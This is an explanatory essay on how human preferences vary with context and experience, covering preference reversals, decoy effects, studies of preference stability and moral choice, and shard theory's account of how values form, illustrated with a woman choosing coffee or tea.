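# How human values depend on context and experience, and what that means for modelling preferences

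## What does it mean for a preference to depend on context?

People rank the same things differently in different situations, and their rankings also change over the years with experience. Economists, psychologists and philosophers have studied this largely separately. More recently, people who build statistical models of human choices, some of them for training AI systems, have studied it too. Decision theory, the formal study of rational choice, spent most of its history on agents whose preferences never change, as Strohmaier and Messerli (2023) point out in *Preference Change*. Economists made a similar assumption, treating people as if their past had not shaped their preferences. Bowles (1998), in *Endogenous Preferences*, illustrates this assumption with a passage in which Thomas Hobbes asks readers to picture men who have just sprung from the earth like mushrooms, fully grown and without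 ties to anyone.

Suppose a woman drinks coffee at the office and tea at her mother's house. Her preference between the two depends on context, so we couldn't reliably predict from either habit what she will order in a café abroad. If her preferences were fixed, we could learn her ranking by watching her choose in one place and apply it everywhere else.

### Preference, value, context and history

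A preference is a person's ranking of one option above another at a particular time and in a particular situation, so "She prefers coffee" is incomplete without saying when and where. Usage differs between disciplines, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. Many economists treat a preference only as a summary of choices and make no claim about the chooser's mental processes. Bowles, by contrast, counts any reason for behaviour, including cravings, habits, religious prohibitions and moral commitments.

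Several items on that list are closer to what most people would call values. A value, such as loyalty to family or a liking for quiet, influences many of a person's choices. Shard theory, a recent account of how people come to care about things, uses the word more broadly, for any contextual influence on a decision. Her preference for tea on a particular Sunday may come from a value, or it may come from having run out of coffee.

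A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. For example, a utility function that gives coffee a 2 and tea a 1 describes someone who prefers coffee.

Context means everything about a choice other than the options' own features, including the place, the company, the wording, the other options and the chooser's bodily state. In *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, Dietrich and List (2016) allow a context to have two parts: the set of available options and a description of everything else, which can include background music, room temperature or whether the chooser is drunk. Two contexts can therefore offer the same options and still differ. An environment is a lasting setting, such as an office, with its own typical options and consequences. A context is the particular situation in which someone chooses, such as being in that office at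 nine o'clock on a Tuesday with a headache and a full pot of coffee on the counter.

A person's history is the sequence of things that have happened to her, whether or not she remembers them. Episodic memory is memory of particular past events, such as the afternoon her mother taught her to warm the teapot. She may forget that afternoon and still warm the pot. Her current state is what her history has left in her by now, including her memories, habits and tastes.

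With these terms the puzzle has an exact form. In the classical theory, as Dietrich and List set it out, a ranking explains a person's choices if, in every context K, she chooses the options that she ranks at least as high as everything else available:

C(K) = {x in K : x ≽ y for every y in K}

Suppose a woman always chooses coffee at her office and tea at her mother's house, though both places offer both drinks. Her choices imply that she ranks coffee strictly above tea at the office and tea strictly above coffee at her mother's house. No single ranking can put each drink strictly above the other, so either the options were not really the same in both places, or something besides the options affected her choice.

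### Five explanations and a café abroad

Suppose she is on holiday alone, and at four in the afternoon she walks into a café that sells good coffee and good tea at the same price.

The simplest explanation is that the two places offer different options. The office has a coffee machine but no kettle, and her mother keeps no coffee. In that case, her choices show only that she prefers either drink to nothing, so they don't help predict what she will order at the café. The available options can also affect her choice when both drinks are on offer. One of Dietrich and List's imaginary choosers is too polite to take the last fruit of its kind from a basket. Similarly, if her mother has plenty of tea but only one spoonful of coffee left, the woman may take tea even though she wants coffee. She then orders coffee at the café because there is plenty of it.

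Perhaps instead her preference is the same in both places and only her beliefs about the drinks differ. She wants a fresh, flavourful hot drink, ideally coffee. She thinks her mother's coffee has sat in the cupboard since spring, but she sees a grinder behind the café's counter, so she orders coffee there. Bowles gives the example of a person who enjoys ice cream partly because he believes it won't make him fat. This account predicts that she would not order coffee at the café if a guidebook had warned her about the local coffee, and that she would choose it at her mother's if there were a fresh bag of beans on the shelf.

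Another possible explanation is her bodily state. She reaches the office at nine after too little sleep, and she visits her mother on Sunday afternoons, rested and fed. Caffeine is worth more to her when she is tired, whichever building she is in. At four in the afternoon on holiday, we would therefore expect her to choose tea if she is rested, but coffee if she came off a night flight that morning. How she slept would predict her choice better than which country she is in.

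A value may also be active in only one of the two places. At her mother's table she cares about sharing her mother's ritual, but this doesn't affect what she drinks at work. *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences* (Bowles and Polanía-Reyes, 2012) presents an economic model in which people have a range of motives, from spiteful to generous, and the situation affects how much each one counts. The paper examines what happens to public-spirited motives when someone offers money. Ignoring the size of the payment, such a motive has strength λ₀ when no payment is offered and λ₀(1 + λc) when one is. The baseline λ₀ belongs to the person, and λc measures how the presence of money changes the motive's strength. If λc is −1, the motive has no effect in that situation, but she still has it and it will count again elsewhere.

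In an experiment by Irlenbusch and Ruchala, which Bowles and Polanía-Reyes reanalyse, German students could contribute to a common pot. With no bonus, self-interest alone would have led them to contribute 25 units, but they averaged 37. When the highest contributor stood to win a large bonus, self-interest alone predicted 50 units and they averaged 53, so the amount they gave beyond self-interest fell from 12 units to 3. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes estimate that the presence of a bonus removed about 21 percent of the generous motive's effect, and that the loss grew with the size of the bonus. A laboratory game played for money is very different from family life, but the experiment does show that a motive can affect behaviour more in one situation than in another.

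What she orders in the café depends on how the value works. Dietrich and List separate which properties matter to a person in a given context from how she ranks bundles of those properties. Different properties may matter to her in different places, so that familiarity counts at her mother's house and caffeine counts at work. Or she may care everywhere about drinking what her host drinks, and her mother is the only host in the data. Alone in the café she has no host, so she will order coffee if she otherwise likes it better. If a local friend invites her there and orders tea, she will have tea if she always follows her host, but coffee if she cares about tea only at her mother's house.

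If different properties matter to a person in different contexts, her choices are harder to forecast than they look. Dietrich and List give three rules for extending a person's past choices to a new context. Even the most permissive requires the new context to match an observed one on every feature that may have changed what matters to her. With only two observed contexts, every listed feature on which they differ has to be treated as one that may have done so. Suppose the list is just "colleagues present" and "mother present". The office has colleagues, her mother's house has her mother, and the café has neither, so the rule gives no forecast for the café. If she also makes coffee at home, alone, when she could have made tea, the café matches her kitchen on both features and the forecast is coffee.

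The last explanation is habit. She drank tea at that table from the age of twelve and took up coffee in her first job, and in each place she now repeats what she has done many times, without asking what the drink is for. Bowles compares learning preferences to picking up an accent, which may be intentional but need not be. He also argues that likes and habits that begin with mere exposure or repetition can become lasting reasons for behaviour, with effects far from where the person acquired them. There is good evidence that where people used to live affects what they buy now. Bronnenberg, Dube and Gentzkow, in *The evolution of brand preferences*, found this effect by comparing American shoppers who had lived in different places, holding constant what the shops around them now supplied. Brand preferences explained 40 percent of the geographic variation in market shares. The study covered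 brands of packaged goods, so it does not settle whether a taste for tea would persist in the same way when she is somewhere else.

In the café, the habit explanation again leads to more than one prediction. She will order tea if her habit is tied to the time, four o'clock, and coffee if it is tied to the hiss of a coffee machine. If neither cue is strong enough, she may follow the older habit or the more frequent one. To tell which applies, the forecaster has to know something about her past or the traces it has left.

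So the same two observations support coffee, tea or no forecast. Another hundred mornings at the office would make the office forecast very good but would not improve the café forecast. The Paris School of Economics, in a summary of *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, calls fitting a ranking to choices already on record "postdicting". Her record may well look consistent even if it can't support a forecast for the café. Vlaev (2018), in *Local Choices*, reviews evidence that people's choices are often consistent within a context and unstable between contexts. He attributes this to people working out many of their preferences on the spot.

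Changing one thing at a time would separate the explanations. For example, her mother could spend a morning at the office and bring a kettle. If the woman drinks tea in order to share it with her mother, she should then drink tea at work. If she drinks coffee there because she is short of sleep, her mother's presence should make no difference. Such tests rarely happen in real life, and several of the explanations can be true at once.

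Describing her preferences more carefully does not help either. *Deconfusing Human Values Research Agenda v1* (2020), a set of research notes on what an AI system would have to learn about people, contrasts a general preference, such as liking cake better than cookies, with a preference for cake at this moment. General statements can lead to contradictions, as "she prefers coffee" does on Sundays. Statements about one moment avoid the contradiction but give little guidance about the next moment.

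### Variation between situations and lasting change

All the differences so far could happen within a single week of her life. Preferences also change permanently, and an observer can easily confuse a permanent change with an effect of context.

Bowles and Polanía-Reyes illustrate this from their own kitchens. Living in Italy, they ate far more pasta than they had in their countries of origin. They may simply have been doing as the Romans do, or they may have come to like pasta. Watching them eat in Italy could not settle it. What they ate back in Bogotá or Santa Fe would: a return to potatoes and arepas would mean that the preference had depended on the situation, and continued pasta would mean that their tastes had changed. They call preferences of the reversible sort "state-dependent" and preferences that experience has altered "endogenous". (Their "state" is the state of the situation,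 close to what context means here, and not the person's current state.)

Let U(x, c, s) be the utility of drink x to the woman in context c, given her current state s. Her preferences vary between situations when c changes and s stays the same, as when she is at work on Monday and at her mother's on Sunday. A lasting change is a change in s, which shows if she chooses differently when offered the same drinks at the same table ten years later. Tiredness is part of c because a night's sleep undoes it, whereas a habit is part of s.

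A preference can change for good without any change in the wants beneath it. If a coffee drinker reads that coffee is ruining her sleep and gives it up permanently, she has learned a fact, but she still wants to sleep, as she did before. Philosophers distinguish this from a change in the wants that other wants rest on. Dietrich and List (2013), in *Where do preferences come from?*, model one way in which preferences can change without any new information about the options, which is that properties that never mattered to the person begin to matter. For example, she may always have known that coffee growers earned very little, and one year she starts to mind.

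Habits depend on both past experience and the present situation. Years of repetition changed her, but the change shows only where the right cues are present. This makes the pasta test less decisive than it looks. Suppose she moves abroad for five years, drinks coffee every afternoon, then comes home and accepts tea from her mother. By the test, her taste for afternoon coffee depended on the situation. But her mother's table is the one place with all the cues for her old habit, and she might drink coffee every afternoon everywhere else for the rest of her life. A fair test needs a place she associates with neither period. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes are cautious about their laboratory evidence for a related reason. They count it as a sign of lasting change when the effect of a payment persists after the payment stops, but they grant that other explanations are usually possible. The learning they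 have in mind takes years, often in youth, which is much longer than an afternoon's experiment.

Two questions remain open. The first is why a person's values affect her choices in some settings but not others, and why only some of what she learns in one setting carries over to others. The second is how much about her a model must represent to predict her preferences in a new setting. Her orders at two addresses are plainly too little. A full record of her life would presumably be enough, but nobody has one, and she has forgotten most of what happened to her. A description of her current state might do just as well, if there were a way to find out what that state is.

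## How much do preferences vary between situations and over time?

People's choices can depend on where they are, as when a woman drinks coffee at work and tea at her mother's house. People can also reverse a preference in the same place because someone has asked the question in a different form.

### Effects of the question and of the other options

In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported that many people who choose the safer of two gambles with similar average payoffs still put a higher price on the riskier one. For example, the safer gamble might offer 35 chances in 36 of winning $4 and one chance in 36 of losing $1, while the riskier one offers 11 chances in 36 of winning $16 and 25 chances in 36 of losing $1.50. Each is worth about $3.85 on average.

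The economists David Grether and Charles Plott doubted that the result mattered for economics, and in 1979 they repeated the experiment with real money. When students had chosen the safer gamble, they priced the riskier one higher 70 percent of the time. When they had chosen the riskier gamble, they priced the safer one higher only 13 percent of the time. Carelessness would produce some reversals, but we wouldn't expect it to produce so many more in one direction. A common explanation is that because a price is a sum of money, people setting one start from the largest prize and don't lower it enough for the odds. In 1996 James Cox and Grether found that the lopsided pattern disappeared after people had practised pricing the gambles several times in a certain kind of auction.

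Adding an option can also change a choice. In a well-known case from his 2008 book *Predictably Irrational*, the behavioural economist Dan Ariely offered one group of students a subscription to The Economist, either online for $59 or in print and online for $125. 68 percent chose the online subscription and 32 percent chose the combined one. Another group could also choose print alone for $125, which is plainly worse than print and online for the same price. Nobody took it, but 84 percent of this group chose the combined subscription. A person with a single fixed ranking can't behave like this, because adding an option that she ranks below another on offer doesn't change which one comes top.

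Psychologists call the useless option a decoy and its influence the attraction effect. *Preferential attraction effects with visual stimuli* (2022) notes that the effect once seemed large and easy to replicate, but that later studies cast doubt on how widely it applies. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, found that it usually doesn't appear when people taste a drink instead of reading a quality score, or when they judge hotel rooms from photographs. They suggest that people can't easily compare sights and tastes in the way that produces the effect with a table of numbers. Trendl, Stewart and Mullett found no effect at all when people chose among films. Joel Huber and two colleagues, who had discovered the effect in 1982, replied to such failures that it occurs only under certain conditions. For instance, people must notice that the decoy is worse, and they must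 not already strongly prefer one of the other two options.

That reply defends the effect but narrows its scope, since shoppers often do have strong preferences and often see or taste what they are buying. According to *Why Context Influences Preferences Elicited with Willingness to Pay Less Than Preferences Elicited with Choice*, effects of this kind are also weaker when people state what they would pay than when they choose. The same person can therefore look more or less changeable depending on how a researcher questions her.

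### Lasting level, situation and noise

These experiments show that a ranking can move, but not how much of people's everyday behaviour moves with the situation. To measure that, psychologists split each observation into parts. Suppose the coffee drinker rates, several times a month, how much she would like a coffee right now, on a scale from 0 to 10. Her ratings average 7. On Monday at the office she gives a 9. Being at the office may account for 1.5 of the extra two points, and the other half point may mean nothing, because she would have given a slightly different number a minute later. For person u in context c:

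score(u, c) = τ(u) + σ(u, c) + ε(u, c)

Here τ is the person's lasting level, which psychologists call the trait, σ is her response to the situation, which they call the state, and ε is noise. (This "state" passes with the situation, unlike the current state that her history has left in her.) The intraclass correlation is the share of all the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between people:

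ICC = Var(τ) / [Var(τ) + Var(σ) + Var(ε)]

If lasting differences between people have a variance of 4, situations 3 and measurement noise 3, the correlation is 4/10, or 0.4. A perfect measuring instrument would remove the noise and raise the correlation to 4/7, or 0.57, without any change in how much people like coffee. The correlation also depends on who is measured. In a group of people who all love coffee about equally, it could be close to zero even if each person's liking hardly varied from day to day.

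Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, applied this method to Reddit, using three posts each from 1,667 people who had written in at least three forums. Software extracted features from each post, and the language model GPT-4o, rather than the people themselves, used these features to answer standard questionnaires as if it were the author. The questionnaires covered 26 scales of personality, values, motivation and attitudes to risk. The average intraclass correlation was 0.26 with one way of extracting features and 0.28 with another, so 72 to 74 percent of the variation was between posts by the same person.

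That figure includes measurement noise, because Harry and colleagues estimate the effect of the situation and the error together. They give several reasons for thinking that noise is not the main part. One is that the correlations hardly differ between the 26 scales, whereas they would expect pure noise to make them vary more. But the same language model scored every scale from features of the same post, typically under 200 words long, which could add a similar amount of noise to all of them. Indeed, it is odd that attitudes to gambling and general sociability appear almost equally changeable.

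Another reason is that the two methods agree on the overall figure. On any single scale, however, their scores correlate at only 0.06 on average. A post that scores as unusually anxious under one method is barely more likely than any other post to do so under the second. The methods agree much better, at 0.71, on the shape of a post's whole profile. Some of this agreement may come from the questionnaires' different numerical ranges, since the comparison appears to use raw scores. That would make any two profiles resemble each other to some extent.

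The team also subtracted each forum's average from the scores, to check whether local writing styles explained the result. If differences between forums explained much of the variation within persons, removing them should have raised the intraclass correlation. Instead it fell slightly, from 0.273 to 0.266. This is only a rough test, as just 41 of the 645 forums had ten or more posts, but it gives no sign that the forum accounts for much of the 72 to 74 percent. That figure is best read as an upper limit on the effect of the situation in these data. Posts are also not the same as preferences, since a man who writes in despair to a support forum and calmly about pensions elsewhere may want the same things on both occasions.

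People can still differ in substantial, stable ways when the correlation is only 0.27. If the effects of situations and noise are independent across observations, averaging k observations of the same person divides the variance from those effects by k. The correlation between ten-post averages would then be 0.27/(0.27 + 0.73/10), or about 0.79. In 2001, the psychologist William Fleeson found a similar pattern in everyday behaviour. Over two to three weeks, a typical person was sometimes outgoing and sometimes withdrawn, but people's averages were almost perfectly stable. A person's average is a poor predictor of what she will do on a given afternoon, though it may predict her average behaviour over a month very well.

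### Ratings before and after life events

Some preferences change after an event in a person's life. In *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) studied how often this happens in order to build a test of whether language models keep up with a user's changing preferences. Over 13 weeks, 160 people completed seven surveys and gave 83,024 ratings on a seven-point scale. In each survey, they rated 52 everyday preferences, on matters such as food, crowds and competition. They also described something new they planned to do in the next two weeks, chose six preferences it might affect and rated those. Two weeks later, they reported whether they had done it and rated the six again.

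For 470 events that had happened or were under way, the team had all six ratings from both surveys. After 17.5 percent of these events (95 percent confidence interval 13.2 to 21.9), between two and five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points. These shifts averaged 3.64 points, so a person who had been lukewarm about crowds might now be keen on them. The share of events depends heavily on the cut-off for a large shift. It is 69.6 percent with a cut-off of one point, 45.7 percent with two points and 6.6 percent with four.

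Li and colleagues do not compare these figures with periods in which no event took place. They could have used participants who cancelled or delayed their plans for this comparison, but they left those cases out of the estimate. The 17.5 percent figure therefore measures how often large shifts follow an event, including some that would have happened anyway.

Suppose that in any two weeks 13 percent of ratings move by three points or more by chance, each independently of the others. About 18 percent of events would then meet the team's criterion even if events had no effect on anyone. Those events would average 2.2 large shifts each, but the actual average was 2.6, so large shifts occur together more often than independent noise would predict. This could be because one event changed several preferences at once, or because some people filled in some surveys carelessly.

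The participants were also an unusual group. Nearly all were under 40, and 87 percent worked in data annotation or AI training. Two weeks is too short to show whether a change lasts. Someone who rates camping highly just after a good weekend in the hills may prefer hotels again by summer.

### Changed answers to moral questions

Noise is easier to detect when people answer the same question more than once. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two imaginary patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as number of dependent children, years on the waiting list and years of life they stood to gain. Each session contained 60 comparisons. Six of these appeared twice in every session, with the patients and features rearranged to make the repeats harder to recognise. The analysis covers 404 people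 who completed at least three sessions, on average about two days apart. Depending on the comparison, they departed from their own usual answer roughly 6 to 20 percent of the time, and more often when each patient had several advantages over the other.

A person can give varying answers even if her priorities never change. In a standard model of such choices, each patient gets a score that adds up his features according to how much weight the person puts on each. The gap between the scores determines the odds that she chooses patient A over patient B:

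ln[P(A)/P(B)] = Σ β(F) × (A(F) − B(F))

Here β(F) is her weight on feature F, and A(F) and B(F) are the patients' values on it. If the gap is zero, she is equally likely to choose either patient. If it is 2, she chooses A 88 percent of the time and B the other 12 percent, even though her priorities are the same each time.

Her answers should then vary mostly on close calls. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, found this pattern in an earlier study, in which 52 people answered kidney questions in up to ten sessions over two weeks. People gave their own usual answer at least 99 percent of the time on comparisons where almost everyone agreed, and 86 to 88 percent of the time on controversial ones. They took longer over the answers that went against their usual choice, averaging 13.7 seconds rather than 9.1 on one comparison, so haste does not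 explain the difference.

To see whether priorities changed too, Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate statistical model to each person's answers in each session, then compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Models from two sessions with the same person agreed on 79.6 percent of pairs. Some of the disagreement could arise because 60 answers are too few to determine anyone's priorities precisely. To estimate how much, the team ran the same procedure on artificial answers that they generated from one unchanging rule, and those models agreed on 88.6 percent of pairs. So about 11 of the 20 percentage points of disagreement could arise even with a perfectly consistent person. The other nine or so may be due to noise in people's answers, change in their priorities, or both. Models of different people agreed on 73.4 percent of pairs, though each of these used all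 of a person's sessions and so had more data.

The later study, by Keswani and colleagues, has better evidence of change. Models of the same person agreed less the further apart the sessions were. The correlation was weak (−0.12), but noise alone should not produce this pattern, because it should affect sessions two days apart as much as sessions eight days apart. The researchers also fitted models to one session and tested them on later ones. For the 153 people whose answers and models were both relatively unstable, the predictions got steadily worse over time in three out of four tests.

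Other results from the study are harder to interpret. The unstable group appeared to change how much weight they gave to different features. The measure of this rose strongly from session to session, but it adds up the squared changes since the first session, so it can only rise, whether the changes are real or accidental. People with steadier answers came to rely more on the feature that mattered most to them. They may have been making up their minds or getting tired, and Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which from choices alone.

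The study pools changed answers within sessions with those between sessions, but comparing the two rates would have helped separate noise from other causes. Each repeated question appeared twice within a session, minutes apart, when a person's priorities had little time to change, so the rate of changed answers within sessions is a fair estimate of noise. Any higher rate between sessions would point to real change or to differences in circumstances, such as mood. The evidence is consistent with people often deciding close choices differently and some of them also shifting their priorities a little over a week or so.

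### Stability over months and years

People are much steadier when they answer general questions about themselves. In a 2017 study by Renato Frey and colleagues, 1,507 adults completed 39 measures of risk-taking, and 109 of them returned six months later. General willingness to take risks, which the researchers estimated mainly from self-reports, was highly stable. Results from laboratory tasks, such as choosing between gambles for money, were less consistent over time and correlated only weakly with the self-reports.

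One reason may be that a laboratory task measures behaviour on a single, noisy occasion, whereas someone reporting how willing she is to take risks can average over years of decisions. Another may be that people repeat a settled picture of themselves, whatever they actually do. The self-reports were weakly related to laboratory behaviour, which is consistent with this explanation, but they did correlate with real risk-taking such as smoking.

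Basic values are stable in a similar way. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz distinguishes ten of them, including security, achievement, tradition and benevolence, and his questionnaires ask how important each one is as a guide in life. In 2016 Taciano Milfont, Petar Milojev and Chris Sibley reported that several thousand adults in New Zealand largely kept their positions relative to one another over three years, so those who cared most about tradition at the start still tended to do so at the end. Such a ranking could stay the same even if everyone's values changed together, for example if a war made a whole country care more about security. Individuals' values can also change. Anat Bardi and colleagues, who followed several groups for between three months and two years, found in 2009 that people's values changed more if they had been through more life-changing events.

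Schwartz's ten values are also among the 26 scales in the Reddit study, where most of the variation was within persons. Noise probably explains much of the contrast with the questionnaire results, but questionnaires also measure what matters to a person in general, while a post reflects what matters to her in one forum on one evening. She can put family loyalty first for thirty years without it affecting most of what she does at work. Even if her values are stable, predicting her next choice also requires knowing which of them will matter in that situation.

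### Lasting effects of experience

The strongest evidence that experience has long-lasting effects comes from comparing people who have lived through different times. The economists Ulrike Malmendier and Stefan Nagel did this in *Depression Babies*, published in 2011, with American surveys of household finances from 1960 to 2007. For each person they calculated an average of the stock market returns during his or her lifetime:

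A = Σ w(k) × R(k), with w(k) proportional to (age − k)^λ

R(k) is the market's return k years ago, and the weights w(k) add up to one. Every year of a person's life counts equally if λ is zero, and recent years count more if λ is positive. With λ equal to 1, last year's return gets 6.7 percent of the weight for a 30-year-old but 3.3 percent for a 60-year-old. Malmendier and Nagel estimated λ from the data and found that recent returns mattered more, particularly for the young, but that returns from decades earlier still had some influence.

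People who had experienced low returns were less likely to own stocks, and those who did own stocks invested less of their money in them. They also reported being less willing to take financial risks. The comparison accounts for age, household characteristics and the year of the survey. Everyone in a given year faces the same market and can look up the same historical returns, but people still behaved differently depending on which returns they had lived through.

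These people may have come to dislike risk more, or they may have expected stocks to do badly, in which case their preferences could be the same as anyone else's. Malmendier and Nagel found that people who had experienced low stock returns were more pessimistic about the stock market, and that people who had experienced low bond returns were less likely to own bonds. This looks like a change in beliefs about particular investments, since a general dislike of risk would give people no special reason to avoid whichever investment had done badly for them. Their stated unwillingness to take risks doesn't show which explanation is right, because someone who expects to lose money may describe herself as cautious.

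A gamble with known odds is a better test, because people don't need to know the stock market's history to judge it. Luigi Guiso, Paola Sapienza and Luigi Zingales asked clients of an Italian bank, before and after the 2008 financial crisis, what sure sum they would accept instead of an even chance of winning 10,000 euros or nothing. After the crisis the clients accepted considerably less. Changes in their wealth and expected income didn't explain the drop, and the researchers suggest that fear did. This is better evidence that preferences changed, at least towards risk. But the second survey took place within about a year of the crash, so it can't show whether the clients' caution lasted for decades, as the effects of low returns did among Malmendier and Nagel's investors.

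## How does shard theory explain context-dependent values?

The studies of investors found that experience can affect people's choices for decades, but they don't explain how it has such a lasting effect or why it should affect some choices more than others. Shard theory proposes a mechanism for both. Quintin Pope, then a computer science PhD student at Oregon State University, and Alex Turner, then a postdoctoral researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), published it online in September 2022. They were studying how people come to care about things in the hope of training AI systems to care about the right ones. In its introduction to an interview with Pope, AXRP (2023), a podcast on AI safety research, described shard theory as a perspective that focuses on what AI training and human learning within a lifetime have in common.

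CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) gives the example of a person who sees her friend smile. Her brain registers a reward and strengthens the thoughts that led up to it, such as deciding to visit him or tell him a joke, which makes her more likely to have such thoughts in similar situations. Over time she develops a friendship shard, a lasting influence on her decisions that takes effect in circumstances like those in which it formed.

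Some shards are as slight as a momentary urge to eat a biscuit. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher whose work on the brain Pope and Turner drew on heavily, has complained that "desires" would be a better word for them than "values".

### Three assumptions about the brain

Shard theory assumes that most of the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, learns its functions from scratch. Genes set the large-scale wiring, so signals from the eyes arrive at the back of the brain in nearly everyone. But the fine connections start out roughly random, and experience sets their strengths.

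Pope and Turner support this with an argument about what genes can specify. Suppose evolution had favoured people who fear death. To build in that fear directly, genes would have to connect the brain's fear circuits to the neurons that represent death. But a newborn has no concept of death. She learns it later, and the neurons that come to represent it probably differ from person to person, so genes can't specify the connection in advance. They can, however, connect a reward circuit to the taste receptors for sugar, which are in the same place in everyone and work from birth.

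Pope adds that the human genome has only about 3 billion base pairs, while the brain has about 100 trillion connections. This comparison is weaker than it seems, because a short set of instructions can build something intricate, as genes build a heart without listing the position of every cell. The argument about death is better because it depends on where a concept will end up in the brain, not on how much information the genome can hold.

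The brain also learns by prediction. It constantly guesses what it will sense next and corrects itself when it is wrong, without needing a reward. A baby who has watched many spoons fall comes to expect the next one to fall. In this way she builds a world model, an internal picture of what is around her and what would happen if she acted.

Finally, the theory assumes that the brain does reinforcement learning. When something rewarding happens, the brain strengthens the thoughts and actions that led up to it, making them more likely in similar circumstances. Credit assignment is the process that selects which of the preceding thoughts to strengthen. Genes do specify the fairly simple circuits deep in the brain that determine what counts as a reward.

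### From grabbing juice to planning for it

Pope and Turner's main example is a baby and a pouch of juice, and they speculate about what might happen in her brain. She is waving her arms when her hand closes on the pouch, and some of the juice ends up in her mouth. The sugar triggers a reward, and her brain strengthens what it was doing just before, such as closing her hand while a pouch was in view. After a few repetitions, she has something like a reflex to grab any pouch in front of her.

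The reflex is useless when the pouch is behind her. But by now her world model keeps track of things she can't see. If she turns round when she expects the pouch to be behind her, and gets her juice, her brain strengthens the tendency to turn round in that situation. She might learn to crawl to the kitchen in the same way. Each response has its own trigger, but together they make up her juice shard because they all grew out of similar rewards.

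Planning develops from the same process. Her world model has learned to predict the results of her movements, so her brain can simulate a movement before she makes it. If she moves because she expects this to bring a pouch into view, and it leads to juice, her brain strengthens the whole routine. Eventually she can look for juice in a house where she has never had any.

Other rewards produce other shards. Suppose there is juice to her left and a friendly uncle to her right. If she keeps turning from one to the other she reaches neither, so her brain learns to settle on one plan. Pope and Turner describe this as shards bidding for plans. An active shard bids for a plan by affecting her thinking in ways that used to lead to such plans, for instance by bringing the taste of juice to mind. Pope and Turner think that most shards pursue goals only to the extent that a thermostat or a bacterium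 does, so "bidding" does not imply a committee of little people in her head.

They give no formula for bidding. In a neural network that chooses actions, though, different parts of the network can add to or subtract from the score of each action, and the scores determine the probabilities. Applied to shards, the rule would be:

P(plan) ∝ exp[Σ a(i) × b(i, plan)]

Here a(i) is how active shard i is at that moment, from 0 to 1, and b(i, plan) is how strongly it favours the plan when fully active. Suppose the baby's juice shard favours going for the juice with a strength of 2, and her company shard favours going to her uncle with a strength of 1.5. If both are fully active, she goes for the juice 62 percent of the time. If the pouch is out of sight and the juice shard's activity falls to 0.1, she goes for the juice only 21 percent of the time, even though b for the juice is still 2.

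The kidney studies used a similar rule to turn scores into odds, but they gave each feature of a patient a fixed weight. If shard theory is right, those weights should change with what is active in the respondent's mind as she answers.

### Why the baby wants juice and not reward

Pope and Turner argue that the baby acquires influences that steer her towards juice, rather than towards the reward that strengthens those influences, because her brain can only strengthen thoughts she actually had. Just before the reward, she was thinking about the pouch, or at least responding to it, and she had no concept of a reward circuit.

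By the time a child learns at school that she has a reward circuit, she already cares about juice, her uncle and many other things. If someone offers to stimulate the circuit with an electrode for the rest of her life, she evaluates the offer with her existing shards. Most of them weigh against it because the plan involves neither juice nor her uncle.

In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner found that rats would repeatedly press a lever to stimulate certain areas of their own brains through an electrode. This fits shard theory because the rats had already felt the stimulation, which had strengthened the pressing. Someone who has never taken cocaine can avoid it all her life because she knows she might become addicted, but the theory predicts that she will start to want it if she tries it. Adults also know a good deal about what gives them pleasure, and some pursue the feeling for its own sake.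 The argument therefore explains why people don't usually desire reward itself, but it allows for exceptions.

### Context as the signals that reach a circuit

Whether a shard is active depends on what Pope and Turner call the mental context, the signals reaching a given circuit in the brain. They come from the senses, the body, memory and current thoughts. A room affects a person's choice only through these signals. Two people at the same table can be in quite different mental contexts, and a person can change hers without moving, by remembering that she has a dentist's appointment in the morning.

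The woman who drinks coffee at work and tea at her mother's house may be fond of her mother's ritual, but suppose this fondness is usually inactive when she travels. If the waiter's teapot at the café reminds her of the one at home, she may order tea, even though she is alone in a country her mother has never visited. The next afternoon, without that reminder, she might order coffee. A record of place, time and company would show the same context for both afternoons.

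This makes the theory flexible, perhaps too flexible. If her order is surprising, one can always suppose that she had something else in mind. The explanation is informative only with independent evidence of what she was thinking about, such as what she had just seen or what she said.

### A drowning child, Milgram's experiments and a shopper

In 1972 the philosopher Peter Singer pointed out that most of us would wade into a pond to save a drowning child, even if it ruined our clothes, but few of us donate about the price of those clothes to save a child in another country. Singer concluded that we should give more, while Pope and Turner ask why people behave so differently in the two cases. They answer that our concern for children developed around actual children, whose faces and cries now strongly trigger it. A sentence about child mortality provides hardly any of these triggers, so the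 same concern has less influence on what we do.

People may also doubt that their money will reach the child, or feel that the duty falls on someone else. To separate these explanations, researchers could keep the facts about the charity the same and change only how vividly people picture the child. Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic tried something like this in 2007. People who had earned $5 gave an average of $2.38 after reading about one hungry girl in Mali, but $1.14 after reading statistics about hunger in Africa. Those who read both gave $1.43. This fits shard theory, since the statistics may have drawn their attention away from the girl. But in 2023, Maximilian Maier and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment from the same paper with a larger sample and found no difference in giving between people shown an identified victim and people shown statistics.

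Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the early 1960s provide more detail. An experimenter told each participant to give another man electric shocks for wrong answers, rising to 450 volts. The other man was an actor and the shocks were fake. Milgram varied how close the participant was to the victim and to the experimenter:

| Condition | Participants who went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Victim in another room, heard only banging on the wall | 26 of 40 |
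| Victim's protests audible from the next room | 25 of 40 |
| Victim in the same room | 16 of 40 |
| Participant must press the victim's hand onto the shock plate | 12 of 40 |
| Experimenter gives his orders by telephone | 9 of 40 |
| Two experimenters give contradictory orders | 0 of 20 |

Pope and Turner would say that most participants had learned both to obey authorities and to avoid hurting people. A man in pain at arm's length strongly activates the reluctance to hurt, but an experimenter on the telephone only weakly activates the tendency to obey. Some of the men who got their orders by telephone gave weaker shocks than instructed and told the experimenter they were raising the voltage, because they didn't want to hurt the victim or defy the experimenter.

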